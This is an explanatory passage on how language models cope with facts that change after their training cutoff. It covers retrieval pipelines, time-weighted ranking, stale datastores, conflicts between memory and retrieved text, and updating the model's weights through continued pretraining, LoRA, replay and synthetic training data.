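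A model that treats the end of its training text as the present may deny later events. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a question about when the boxer George Foreman died. Foreman died on 21 March 2025, but a model may answer that he "is still alive as of 2025". This is a reasonable conclusion from text written while he was alive. The mistake is to treat the lack of a reported death as evidence that he hasn't died, when any report would have come after the training text ended. A better answer would be that Foreman was alive at the model's cutoff but may have died since. The marking model in LLMLagBench can make a similar mistake and give the denial a high score.

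Telling the model the date corrects much of this. Developers commonly include it in the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's first message. A model that has both today's date and its own cutoff can treat the period between them as unknown. For example, *Claude Fable 5 Knowledge Cutoff* (2026), a chatbot answer that a user published online, compares the cutoff of January 2026 with the current date, 10 June, and concludes that anything from February onwards calls for a search.

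The date alone cannot supply the missing facts. The model needs a web search for those, and it has to detect that the question depends on the date. Pęzik and colleagues note that models with search tools may fail to detect this when the wording gives no hint of it. The question about lead in workers' blood contains no word such as "current" or "latest".

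## How retrieval supplies current facts and where it fails

Several steps lie between a new document in the datastore and a correct answer, and retrieval can fail at any of them.

### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, since a whole report would take up too much of the context window. A short passage is easier to match to a precise question, but it may lack context the reader needs. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) searched the web for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. The researchers therefore used passages of 512 tokens, or 300 to 400 English words, and started a new one every 256 tokens so that a sentence cut off at the end of one passage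 would appear whole in the next.

An embedding model, which is a neural network trained to compare texts, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the system usually compares the two by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The top line multiplies the vectors' corresponding numbers and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides by the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. With only two numbers per vector, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage at (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a passage at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0.

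Comparing a question with every vector in a large datastore would be slow, so an index groups the vectors in advance and the software searches only the most promising groups. This faster search may occasionally miss the best match.

Many systems also use an older method that counts words. BM25, the best-known version, gives a passage a high score if it contains the words of the question, especially rare ones. It can't connect "Who runs the maker of Photoshop?" with a passage that mentions only Adobe's chief executive, because the two share no important words. Vector search can make that connection, though it is harder to tell why it ranked one passage above another. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining the two methods often works better than either alone. A reranker, which is a slower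 but more accurate model, may then compare the best candidates with the question and reorder them.

Finally, the software copies the top few passages into the context window with the question and some instructions. Liu and colleagues, for example, took the top four and told the model to answer only from those. Some systems add today's date and the date of each document. The model then writes its answer.

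None of these steps checks whether a passage is still true. Similarity measures a passage's topic, and "Adobe's chief executive is Shantanu Narayen" has the same topic as "Adobe's chief executive is Anil Chakravarthy".

### Searches that the model runs itself

The basic pipeline runs one search for every question. In assistants such as ChatGPT, the model now decides whether to search, writes its own queries and can search again after reading the results. Liu and colleagues tested a small version of this loop, with at most three steps. At each step the model had to produce either a search query of three to ten words or a final answer. Commercial assistants can take many more steps and open whole pages.

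Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When these assistants searched, they averaged between 1.8 (Claude) and 4.6 (Grok) queries per prompt. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time and could use each set of results to write the next query. Queries became more specific from round to round as the models added dates, places and names.

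The assistants also searched different parts of the web. ChatGPT collected about 43 web addresses per prompt, and DeepSeek about 14. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sources for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's results. People who ask different assistants the same question on the same day may therefore get answers drawn from quite different pages.

Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each of the four companies to compare when they searched. They then switched search off and repeated the prompts that had led to a search. Language models scored the answers for factual accuracy out of 5. Newer models have since replaced all four that were tested.

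| Model | Prompts that led to a search | Accuracy with search | Accuracy on the same prompts without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |

The rows cover different sets of prompts, so they don't show which model is most accurate. Searching clearly helped three of the models, while it slightly lowered Claude's accuracy but made its answers more complete. The scores are rough, since human markers came within one point of the automatic score only 67–77% of the time.

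Developers can use the system prompt to influence when a model searches. When Amani and colleagues gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. It still searched on more than three times as many prompts as GPT-5.3-chat, so most of the difference between the two came from the models themselves.

### Ranking by date

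Since similarity ignores age, some systems add a term for it. Liu and colleagues use this score:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × exp(−Δ/τ)

Δ is the distance in days between the passage's date and the period the question asks about, or zero if the date falls within that period. τ sets how quickly the value of a passage fades with distance, and α sets how much similarity counts relative to time. The researchers got their best results with α = 0.75 and τ = 180 days.

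Suppose someone asks on 5 December 2026 who runs Adobe, and the datastore contains two passages, both invented for this example. One, from 5 December 2024, reads "Shantanu Narayen is Adobe's chief executive" and matches the question closely. The other, from 28 November 2026, reads "Anil Chakravarthy takes over at Adobe on Tuesday" and matches it slightly less well.

| Passage | Similarity | Distance in time | exp(−Δ/τ) | Score |
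|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayen, two years old | 0.90 | 730 days | 0.02 | 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.68 |
| Chakravarthy, one week old | 0.80 | 7 days | 0.96 | 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.84 |

The Narayen passage ranks first on similarity alone, but with the time term the Chakravarthy passage ranks well above it. If the question is who ran Adobe in December 2024, the older Narayen passage ranks first again, scoring 0.93 against 0.61, because it falls within the relevant period. A simpler rule that always prefers recent documents would get this question wrong.

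When Liu and colleagues switched off time-aware ranking in their full system with GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 92.0% on questions about a single event and from 66.5% to 57.8% on questions that combine several dates.

The choice of τ matters more when a datastore covers many subjects. Other systems use a half-life, the time for a passage's time score to halve. A τ of 180 days equals a half-life of about 125 days. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses a half-life of 14 days, and the agent software OpenClaw uses 30, according to *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026). A half-life of 14 days may suit news about an election campaign, but it would reduce the time score of a two-month-old article on Adobe's management to near zero, even if nothing had changed since.

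Time weighting can also push current passages out of the search results. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test search engine from successive monthly copies of Wikipedia, containing both current and outdated versions of each article. Without time weighting, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. With time weighting, the figures fell to 50% for outdated documents and 70% for current ones. Presumably, recently edited but irrelevant pages displaced some of the current documents.

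Many systems pick a short list of passages by similarity and rank only that list by date, so the date ranking cannot recover a passage that the list left out. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* reports that on varied material the newest relevant item is often missing from the list. Its evaluation scores the whole collection instead, which takes more computation as the collection grows.

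### Missed searches and missing passages

A search system helps only if the model uses it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested whether models search when they need to. They used 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, and 200 about widely known facts, which should not require a search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did well, searching on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others.

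Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, but it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. On the other 152, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, guessed correctly 42 times and guessed wrong 20 times. It therefore often declined to answer when a search would probably have supplied the answer.

GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Small searched more often when a news question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98–99% of questions with such a cue and 77–82% of those without one. Mistral Small searched on 34% and 2%, respectively.

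The study was small, with one run per question. Faults in the test software made the search results for two other models, from Google and Anthropic, impossible to interpret. Most of the models were also instructed to search only for current or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received this instruction because of a programming error. The findings therefore apply more to particular products in 2025 than to models in general.

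Making models search more often has its own drawbacks. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models less likely to decline unanswerable ones. Reasoning models were especially prone to unnecessary searches, and in long conversations one such search tended to lead to more.

Search can also miss the passage that answers the question. In Ouyang and colleagues' test engine, the current document was missing from the top five results for 13% of questions even without time weighting, and from the top 50 for 4%. These were questions about Wikipedia, and the right article was certain to be in the collection. On the live web, the right page may be behind a paywall or too new for the search engine to have indexed.

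When the retrieved passages don't cover a point, the model may fill the gap from its weights. Amani and colleagues broke assistants' answers into single claims and checked each against the pages the assistant had retrieved. They found no support for at least 15–20% of the claims, which probably came from the weights. In ChatGPT's answers, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation beside them. An answer about Adobe could take the new chief executive's name from this week's news and the deputies' names from the weights, without indicating which is which.

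### Old versions in the datastore

Datastores accumulate old versions of facts because adding a document doesn't remove the ones it makes obsolete. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured the effect on 468 facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or a country's head of government. The datastore held every version as a separate statement. Ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of questions about the current value and the current statement first for 46%. This is roughly what chance would produce, since both statements name the subject of the question equally clearly.

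Sorting the top two results by date raised the share of correct first results to 93%. But for 97% of questions, the top five results still contained both a current and an outdated version of the statement, so the outdated one usually stayed in the context window.

Murshed then tested whether these leftover versions affect a model's answers. Two systems returned the same first statement for every question, but one had deleted the old versions and the other had kept them. When the statements carried no dates, deleting the old versions raised accuracy by 30 percentage points with one model and 66 with another. A retrieval test that scores only the first result would have rated the two systems as equal.

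Ouyang and colleagues found a similar problem even when models could see dates. They used Wikipedia's edits to generate 96,124 questions whose answers had changed, and tested models on 10,000 of them. The prompt included the current date, the date of each document's last edit and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1. The table shows average scores, as percentages, for prompts with three passages. One passage was always current. The other two were either both irrelevant, or one was irrelevant and the other outdated.

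| Model | No outdated passage | One outdated passage | Wrong answers without → with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 67 | 4% → 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 48 | 5% → 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73 | 35 | 4% → 20% |

Irrelevant passages did little harm by comparison. Raising their number from two to six lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by less than one point. An outdated passage is more harmful because it appears to answer the question. When the search found only outdated passages, the models gave more wrong answers than when it found nothing useful, because with nothing useful they tended to decline to answer.

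The order of the passages also mattered, but the better order differed between models. Given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B scored 84 when the newer one came first and 61 when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 8 and 62, respectively.

These three models are from 2024, and stronger ones probably make better use of dates. As Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, the test was also unusually hard because its outdated documents were earlier versions of the same articles and closely resembled the current ones. Old pages on the web vary much more.

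Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested an ordinary RAG system on changing facts about software, such as configuration settings and package versions. The model gave superseded values 15–40% of the time when it had to answer and 5–30% when it could decline. When the system removed old values from the datastore, the rate fell to 0–3%, whether or not the model could decline.

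### Rewriting old entries when news arrives

A system must recognise old values before it can remove them. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ERASE, a method that does this whenever a new document arrives. ERASE's datastore consists of short factual statements, each with a record of when it was true.

Suppose an article reports that Charles has become king after the death of Queen Elizabeth II. ERASE first retrieves the stored statements most similar to the article, including "Queen Elizabeth II is head of state of Scotland". A language model then classifies each statement as supported, contradicted or unaffected by the article. The system either marks a contradicted statement as false from that date or rewrites it, in this case by replacing the queen's name with Charles's. Finally, the model extracts new facts from the article and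 adds them. Ordinary RAG would add the article and leave the old statement in place.

Li and colleagues tested ERASE on a stream of 1,149 news articles and on invented conversations in which details such as the speakers' jobs and hobbies changed. They report that it was 7–13 percentage points more accurate than ordinary RAG with Mixtral 8x7B and 6–10 points more accurate with Llama 3 8B. After all the news had arrived, ERASE also answered more questions about the starting situation correctly, at 65% compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

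Rewriting old entries accounts for only part of the gain. The researchers also tested a system that stored separate facts, as ERASE does, but never revised them. In the conversations, for facts that had changed once, Llama 3 8B scored 57.8% with ordinary RAG, 62.6% with unrevised facts and 65.3% with ERASE. Most of that improvement came from storing facts separately. Extracting facts also loses some detail, and ERASE scored two to four points lower than ordinary RAG for facts that had not changed.

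ERASE struggles with consequences that a document doesn't mention. If Bob announces that he has left Microsoft for Google, Jane at Microsoft is no longer his colleague, but the datastore may still contain a separate statement that she is. On such changes, ERASE did no better than keeping unrevised facts, and accuracy was mostly between 20% and 32%. The system often failed to retrieve the statement that needed changing.

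Processing a new document takes about 25 times as many tokens as answering a question. Li and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because people ask far more questions than they publish documents. Their argument seems reasonable for a search engine, but less so for a fast-growing company archive that few people consult.

Murshed's experiments show how much such methods depend on recognising that two statements concern the same fact. A system that matched exact names and overwrote the old version was right 97% of the time when every statement used the full name, but only 17% of the time when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the Mexican politician Marcelo Ebrard. Giving the system a list of short forms raised the 17% to 78%. Murshed's rebuilt version of ERASE corrected outdated entries, but with the smaller of two language models it also altered neighbouring facts.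 Another system, Graphiti, marked old facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks.

### Sources that disagree

Documents can disagree for reasons other than age. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions, retrieved about nine search results for each and asked trained annotators to classify any disagreement. In 115 cases the results gave different but compatible parts of the answer, and in another 115 they reported conflicting opinions or research findings. Outdated pages caused the conflict in 62 cases and misinformation in five. The researchers had chosen questions likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions don't describe the web as a whole.

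Cattan and colleagues argue that how a model should answer depends on why its sources disagree. When search results say that 35, 37 or 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage, the model should use the most recent figure. When sources disagree about whether fasting is good for people with diabetes, it should report the debate, since the latest article isn't necessarily the best one. Time-aware ranking can't distinguish these cases because it gives less weight to every older passage. The models tested often chose the wrong kind of response. Prompting them to consider the type of disagreement first helped considerably, but they still made many errors.

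Retrieval seems to return contradictory evidence often, even for questions with a clear answer. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites 2025 research in which this happened for a quarter of such questions.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when sources conflicted, 13 models followed a consistent credibility ranking of source types, such as governments and newspapers. However, repeating a claim from low-credibility sources could reverse a model's choice. The study used invented conflicts and did not specifically test outdated information. If the effect carries over, models may choose the old fact after a recent change, because most pages will still repeat it for some time.

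*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models followed recency more consistently than explicit statements about source reliability. This tendency would help with the Adobe question but would be harmful if the newest page were a rumour and the older one an official record.

### Memory against the passage

Even when the search finds the right passage, the model may answer from its weights instead. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) cites studies in which models often ignored text that contradicted what they learned in pretraining. Published estimates of how often this happens vary widely, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes much of the variation to the passages that researchers used. A 2021 study replaced one name in an existing passage but left surrounding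 sentences that still fit the original answer, and models kept that answer about 47% of the time. A 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the new answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

Jeripity Venkata placed one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, before each of 450 questions from PopQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The models followed the false sentence less often when they had already answered the question from memory and then saw a sentence contradicting their answer, but Claude still followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%.

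In this second setting, all five models in the study were less likely to change their answers about well-known facts than about obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick changed its answer for 85% of the least popular subjects but only 54% of the most popular. Instructions had an even larger effect. When the conversation contained no earlier answer, models asked to answer only from the document followed it nearly every time, while models asked to use their own knowledge followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

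Smaller open models behave less predictably. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" to 31 models with up to 32 billion weights, then asked for the capital. Larger models relied more on memory, though model families differed widely. Rewording the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points. Replacing the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to accept the false capital.

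Relying on retrieved documents mostly helps a model with current facts, because the documents are usually newer than its weights. The exception is when the model's knowledge is newer than its datastore. Suppose a model released in 2028 has learned from many articles that Chakravarthy runs Adobe, but a search of a company's old files returns only a 2024 profile of Narayen. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that the model could well repeat the older name. The false sentences in that experiment had no dates, so a date on the profile might help, but Ouyang and colleagues' models made many mistakes even when given dates.

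## Updating the weights by further training

To update a model's weights, a developer can train a new model from scratch or train the existing one further. Further training costs far less, but it can damage the model's existing knowledge.

### The options and what they cost

Training from scratch means repeating pretraining on a collection that includes both old and new text. It is the most expensive option. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. It is also the cleanest option, because the training text comes in random order, so no period comes last.

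Continued pretraining resumes next-word training from the existing weights, using newer text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated Llama 3.1 8B with 6 billion tokens on a single server with eight chips. That is 1/2,500 of the text used in the model's original training, and the computation needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens.

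Full fine-tuning also adjusts every weight, but on far fewer examples, often questions with their answers. It can be quick, but it needs a lot of memory because the training software has to store several numbers for each weight. Fine-tuning GPT-3 this way took 1.2 terabytes of memory.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original table of weights, or matrix, and trains two thin matrices beside it:

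W = W₀ + BA

W₀ is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses r, the rank, which is usually small. An attention matrix in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, so at rank 4 the numbers of trained weights compare as follows:

- Full fine-tuning: 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944
- LoRA: 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304

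LoRA trains about 1,500 times fewer weights for this matrix. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original at first. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ without slowing the model, and can subtract it later to undo the update. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 to 350 gigabytes and stored the changes in a 35-megabyte file.

Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention matrices and found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a new task. Learning new facts seems to require a higher rank. When Öncel and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on recent news, continued pretraining of all the weights raised its score from 0.484 to 0.540, where 1 is perfect. LoRA reached 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256.

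The choice of matrices matters too. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned different parts of a small model in full, without adapters. It learned 94% of a set of new facts when they trained only the feed-forward layers, but 1% when they trained only the attention layers. This fits the earlier evidence that feed-forward layers are important for recall. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide from an AI company, recommends adapting all the matrices and using a learning rate about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.)

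LoRA's main advantage over full fine-tuning is that it uses less memory. Estimates of how much computation it saves differ. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* puts its computation at about 67% of full fine-tuning's, but Öncel and colleagues measured no saving in time, since every training step still runs through the whole frozen model. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways, even when their scores match.

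### Why new training damages old knowledge

The training penalty depends only on the text in the current batch. When a model trains on news from 2026, the software changes any weight if doing so lowers the penalty on that news. This can damage weights that help the model recall chemistry, and the penalty does not measure that damage. In ordinary pretraining, a passage about chemistry soon comes up again, and training on it repairs the damage. If the new text contains no chemistry, the damage accumulates, and the result is called catastrophic forgetting.

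In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with 2 million weights, to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to do a second kind of addition. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

Further training can damage some weights more than others. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of models during further training and traced much of the forgetting to the output embeddings, the final table that the model uses to score each possible next token. The damage was concentrated in the entries for tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. A likely reason is that each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the others, so the score of a token that never appears is only lowered. A change to the training procedure removed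 39–68% of the forgetting in seven of eight set-ups, with models of up to 12 billion weights. Repairing the table afterwards recovered less than 5%. If recent writing avoids an older name for a group of people, that name could be among the affected words, although a model still needs it to understand older documents.

Models also differ in how much they can learn without losing earlier knowledge. Marek and colleagues trained two small models mainly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. The model first trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without losing English, while the one trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers often train small commercial models for a very long time to make them cheap to run, which may also make them harder to update.

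### Replay, learning rates and data mixing

The most common remedy is replay, which mixes old text into the new training so that forgetting raises the penalty:

total penalty = penalty on new text + λ × penalty on old text

The developer sets λ, the weight given to the old text. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, gives the example of a Japanese model whose developers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 on a mixture of Japanese and English.

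Outside developers usually lack the original training text, but a model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B, a chat model, only the marker that opens a document. It produced the start of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a piece of computer code. They then fine-tuned it to write Verilog, a language for designing chips, and penalised any change in its next-token probabilities on the generated text. This almost eliminated forgetting. Mixing in another developer's training text and training the model to predict its next tokens in the ordinary way made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model then had to learn that text as well.

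Replay can even help a model learn the new material. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a study in which replay made learning from new text up to twice as efficient. *When to Review* (2026) proposes choosing old examples individually, as a flashcard program does, so that training time goes to those the model is about to forget.

A higher learning rate lets a model learn new material in fewer steps but makes it forget more of the old. Marek and colleagues found that dividing the rate by ten required about ten times as many steps, and that replay allowed a high rate with little forgetting. Developers usually end pretraining at a very low rate, so they have to raise it again (rewarming) before lowering it in a later update. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a method that combined rewarming with a small amount of replay and kept forgetting close to negligible in models of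 405 million and 10 billion weights.

### Eleven years of the web, one month at a time

The largest public test of repeated updating is *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at Apple, used 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl from May 2013 to July 2024. They pretrained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it with about 3 billion tokens from each of the other 113. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on all the months up to its cutoff.

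The table gives results on web pages the researchers kept out of training. Each figure is a model's log perplexity minus the log perplexity of a model trained from scratch on all the months. Lower is better, and 0.08 means a perplexity about 8% higher. "Falling peaks" means that the highest learning rate fell from each month's training to the next.

| Method | Pages from earlier months | Pages from the latest month | Pages from later months |
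|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New text only, falling peaks | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Half new, half old | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half new, half old, falling peaks | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal shares of every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Seven models from scratch | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training on new text alone gave the best results for the latest month and the worst for earlier ones. When half of each update was old text and the peak learning rate fell with each update, the model did almost exactly as well on earlier months as models retrained from scratch every two years. It did better than they did on the latest month, because the newest retrained model was often more than a year old. The continual run used 440 billion tokens in total, while the seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion, 2.6 times as many.

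Continual updating saves tokens when a developer releases a series of models, each built on the last. The last of the seven retrained models took 220 billion tokens, half as many as the whole continual run, so a developer who wanted only a July 2024 model would have done better to start from scratch. Retraining also scored slightly higher on a set of 22 general tests, with 50.6% against 50.1% for the best continual run.

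Old text helped with some subjects and hurt with others. The next table uses the same measure for the latest period, without falling peaks. NumPy and PyTorch are software libraries, and Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers.

| Subject | New text only | Half new, half old | Equal shares of every month | Seven models from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
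| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |

Mathematics changes slowly, and NumPy is old enough that the early crawls contain much of the useful writing about it. PyTorch appeared in 2016, so earlier text contains nothing about it, and replaying that text takes up training time without improving the model's knowledge of PyTorch. If every month gets an equal share, the newest month makes up less than 1% of the training text by 2024.

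A developer normally sets one mixture of old and new text for the whole update, although no single mixture suits every subject. Li and colleagues suggest automatic adjustment of the mixture as a topic for future work. They did not test attitudes or manners. A social convention that has reversed probably resembles PyTorch more than mathematics, and old text may do even more harm there because it would be full of examples of the abandoned usage.

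### Gains and losses in a single update

TiC-LM used models trained for the experiment, whereas Öncel and colleagues updated six existing open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model further on educational web pages from after its cutoff, then tested it on questions drawn from daily news. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about events after the cutoff rose by 1.2 to 6.4 percentage points.

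These gains are small for over a year of web text. The choice of text may partly explain why, since only about 1% of the questions came from articles in the training set. A larger, lower-quality selection of 40 billion tokens was hardly better than the best 6 billion, and in the two models checked, scores levelled off within the first third of the training run.

Five of the six models also improved on questions about events before their cutoffs. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to accidental replay, because 60–70% of the addresses in each new crawl had already appeared in earlier ones. The average improvements are net of many losses. On multiple-choice questions about recent events, OLMo 2 7B, one of the models that learned most, went from wrong to right on 11.8% and from right to wrong on 6.0%. Across all the runs, models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some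 of these changes are probably guesses that came out differently by chance.

The models largely kept their general abilities. Each model's average score on 13 standard tests changed by at most one percentage point, though one model lost six points on a test of common sense. The Llama models, which had the longest pretraining, generally learned less than the others. That agrees with Marek and colleagues' finding about small, heavily trained models, but six models are too few to be conclusive.

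### Why one reading teaches so little

Updates with ordinary web text benefit from repetition, because thousands of pages describe the same major event. The contents of a company handbook or a single news report are not repeated this way. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and tested it with 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. Its score fell below the 39.5% it had achieved before this training. The researchers suggest that heavy training on such a narrow collection harmed the model's general command of English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms.

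One solution, EntiGraph, uses a language model to write more text about the same material. It lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes a passage about how each pair or group of three is related. Even 30 items make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. If a book connects A with B in one chapter and B with C in another, EntiGraph can write a passage that connects A with C directly. Training on 455 million tokens of this text, about 350 for each original token, raised accuracy to 56.2%. Training on simple paraphrases helped much less.

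In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B, whose knowledge ended in September 2022, on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024. Training on the articles alone raised accuracy only modestly. Accuracy kept rising as they added rewritten versions, up to 40 per article, and rewriting in several styles worked better than repeated paraphrasing. The model's own paraphrases worked about as well as those of GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Adding generated questions and answers helped most, although some may have resembled the test questions. With most methods, performance on unrelated tests fell as the amount of training grew.

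*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* goes further by having the model propose ways to study each document, such as building a timeline or linking a new fact to familiar ones, and then write training text based on them. The researchers at Meta compared methods on Llama 3.1 8B using questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia and about company accounts.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Company accounts |
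|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 6% |
| Original documents, repeated | 16% | 10% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 18% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% | 17% |
| Active Reading, without knowledge of the test | 63% | 27% |

Every method that rewrote the documents produced about 4 billion words, but paraphrasing stopped helping well before that point because a model can reword the same content in only so many ways.

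Recall fell when the researchers added other Wikipedia articles to the training set. They raised the learning rate thirtyfold to help the model take in more facts, which damaged its other abilities. Adding general pretraining text restored those abilities and, unexpectedly, recall of the tested facts, even though the number of training steps on those facts had not changed. The full version covered 6 million articles with a trillion tokens of generated text, or roughly 170,000 tokens per article. That may be worthwhile for an encyclopedia, but it is a lot of text to generate and train on for news that will be out of date in a month.

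Paraphrasing suits facts because a fact stays the same when the wording changes. But to learn a convention, such as how people use the full stop in text messages, a model has to learn the wording itself, and a model that paraphrases the examples could easily replace current usage with the older usage it learned in training.

### False answers after fine-tuning

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't know made it hallucinate more often, giving wrong answers to questions it had previously got right. This suggested that teaching a model new facts could make it less reliable in general.

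Kaplan and colleagues, including Gekhman, have since reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They sorted facts into those a model always answered correctly and those it never did, then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 of each. Accuracy on known facts left out of the training set reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the drop came from learning the unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

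One possible explanation is interference between similar facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the model learned a million new facts, its accuracy on places it already knew fell by 39 points if the new places had realistic names, but by no more than 4 if they had codes. The difference is too large to be explained by the weights running out of capacity, or by such training teaching the model to answer whether or not it knows.

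Their simplified account treats the model's memory as a table that links a list of numbers for each place, k, to an answer. Training on one new fact then changes the score of an answer for an existing place by approximately:

change ≈ η × c × (k_new · k_old)

Here η is the learning rate, c depends on the answers involved, and the last term measures how much the two places' numbers overlap. Bergadena's numbers overlap heavily with Milan's, so the update also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. If the same holds for companies, training a model on Adobe's new chief executive would mainly risk making its answers about the heads of similar companies wrong.

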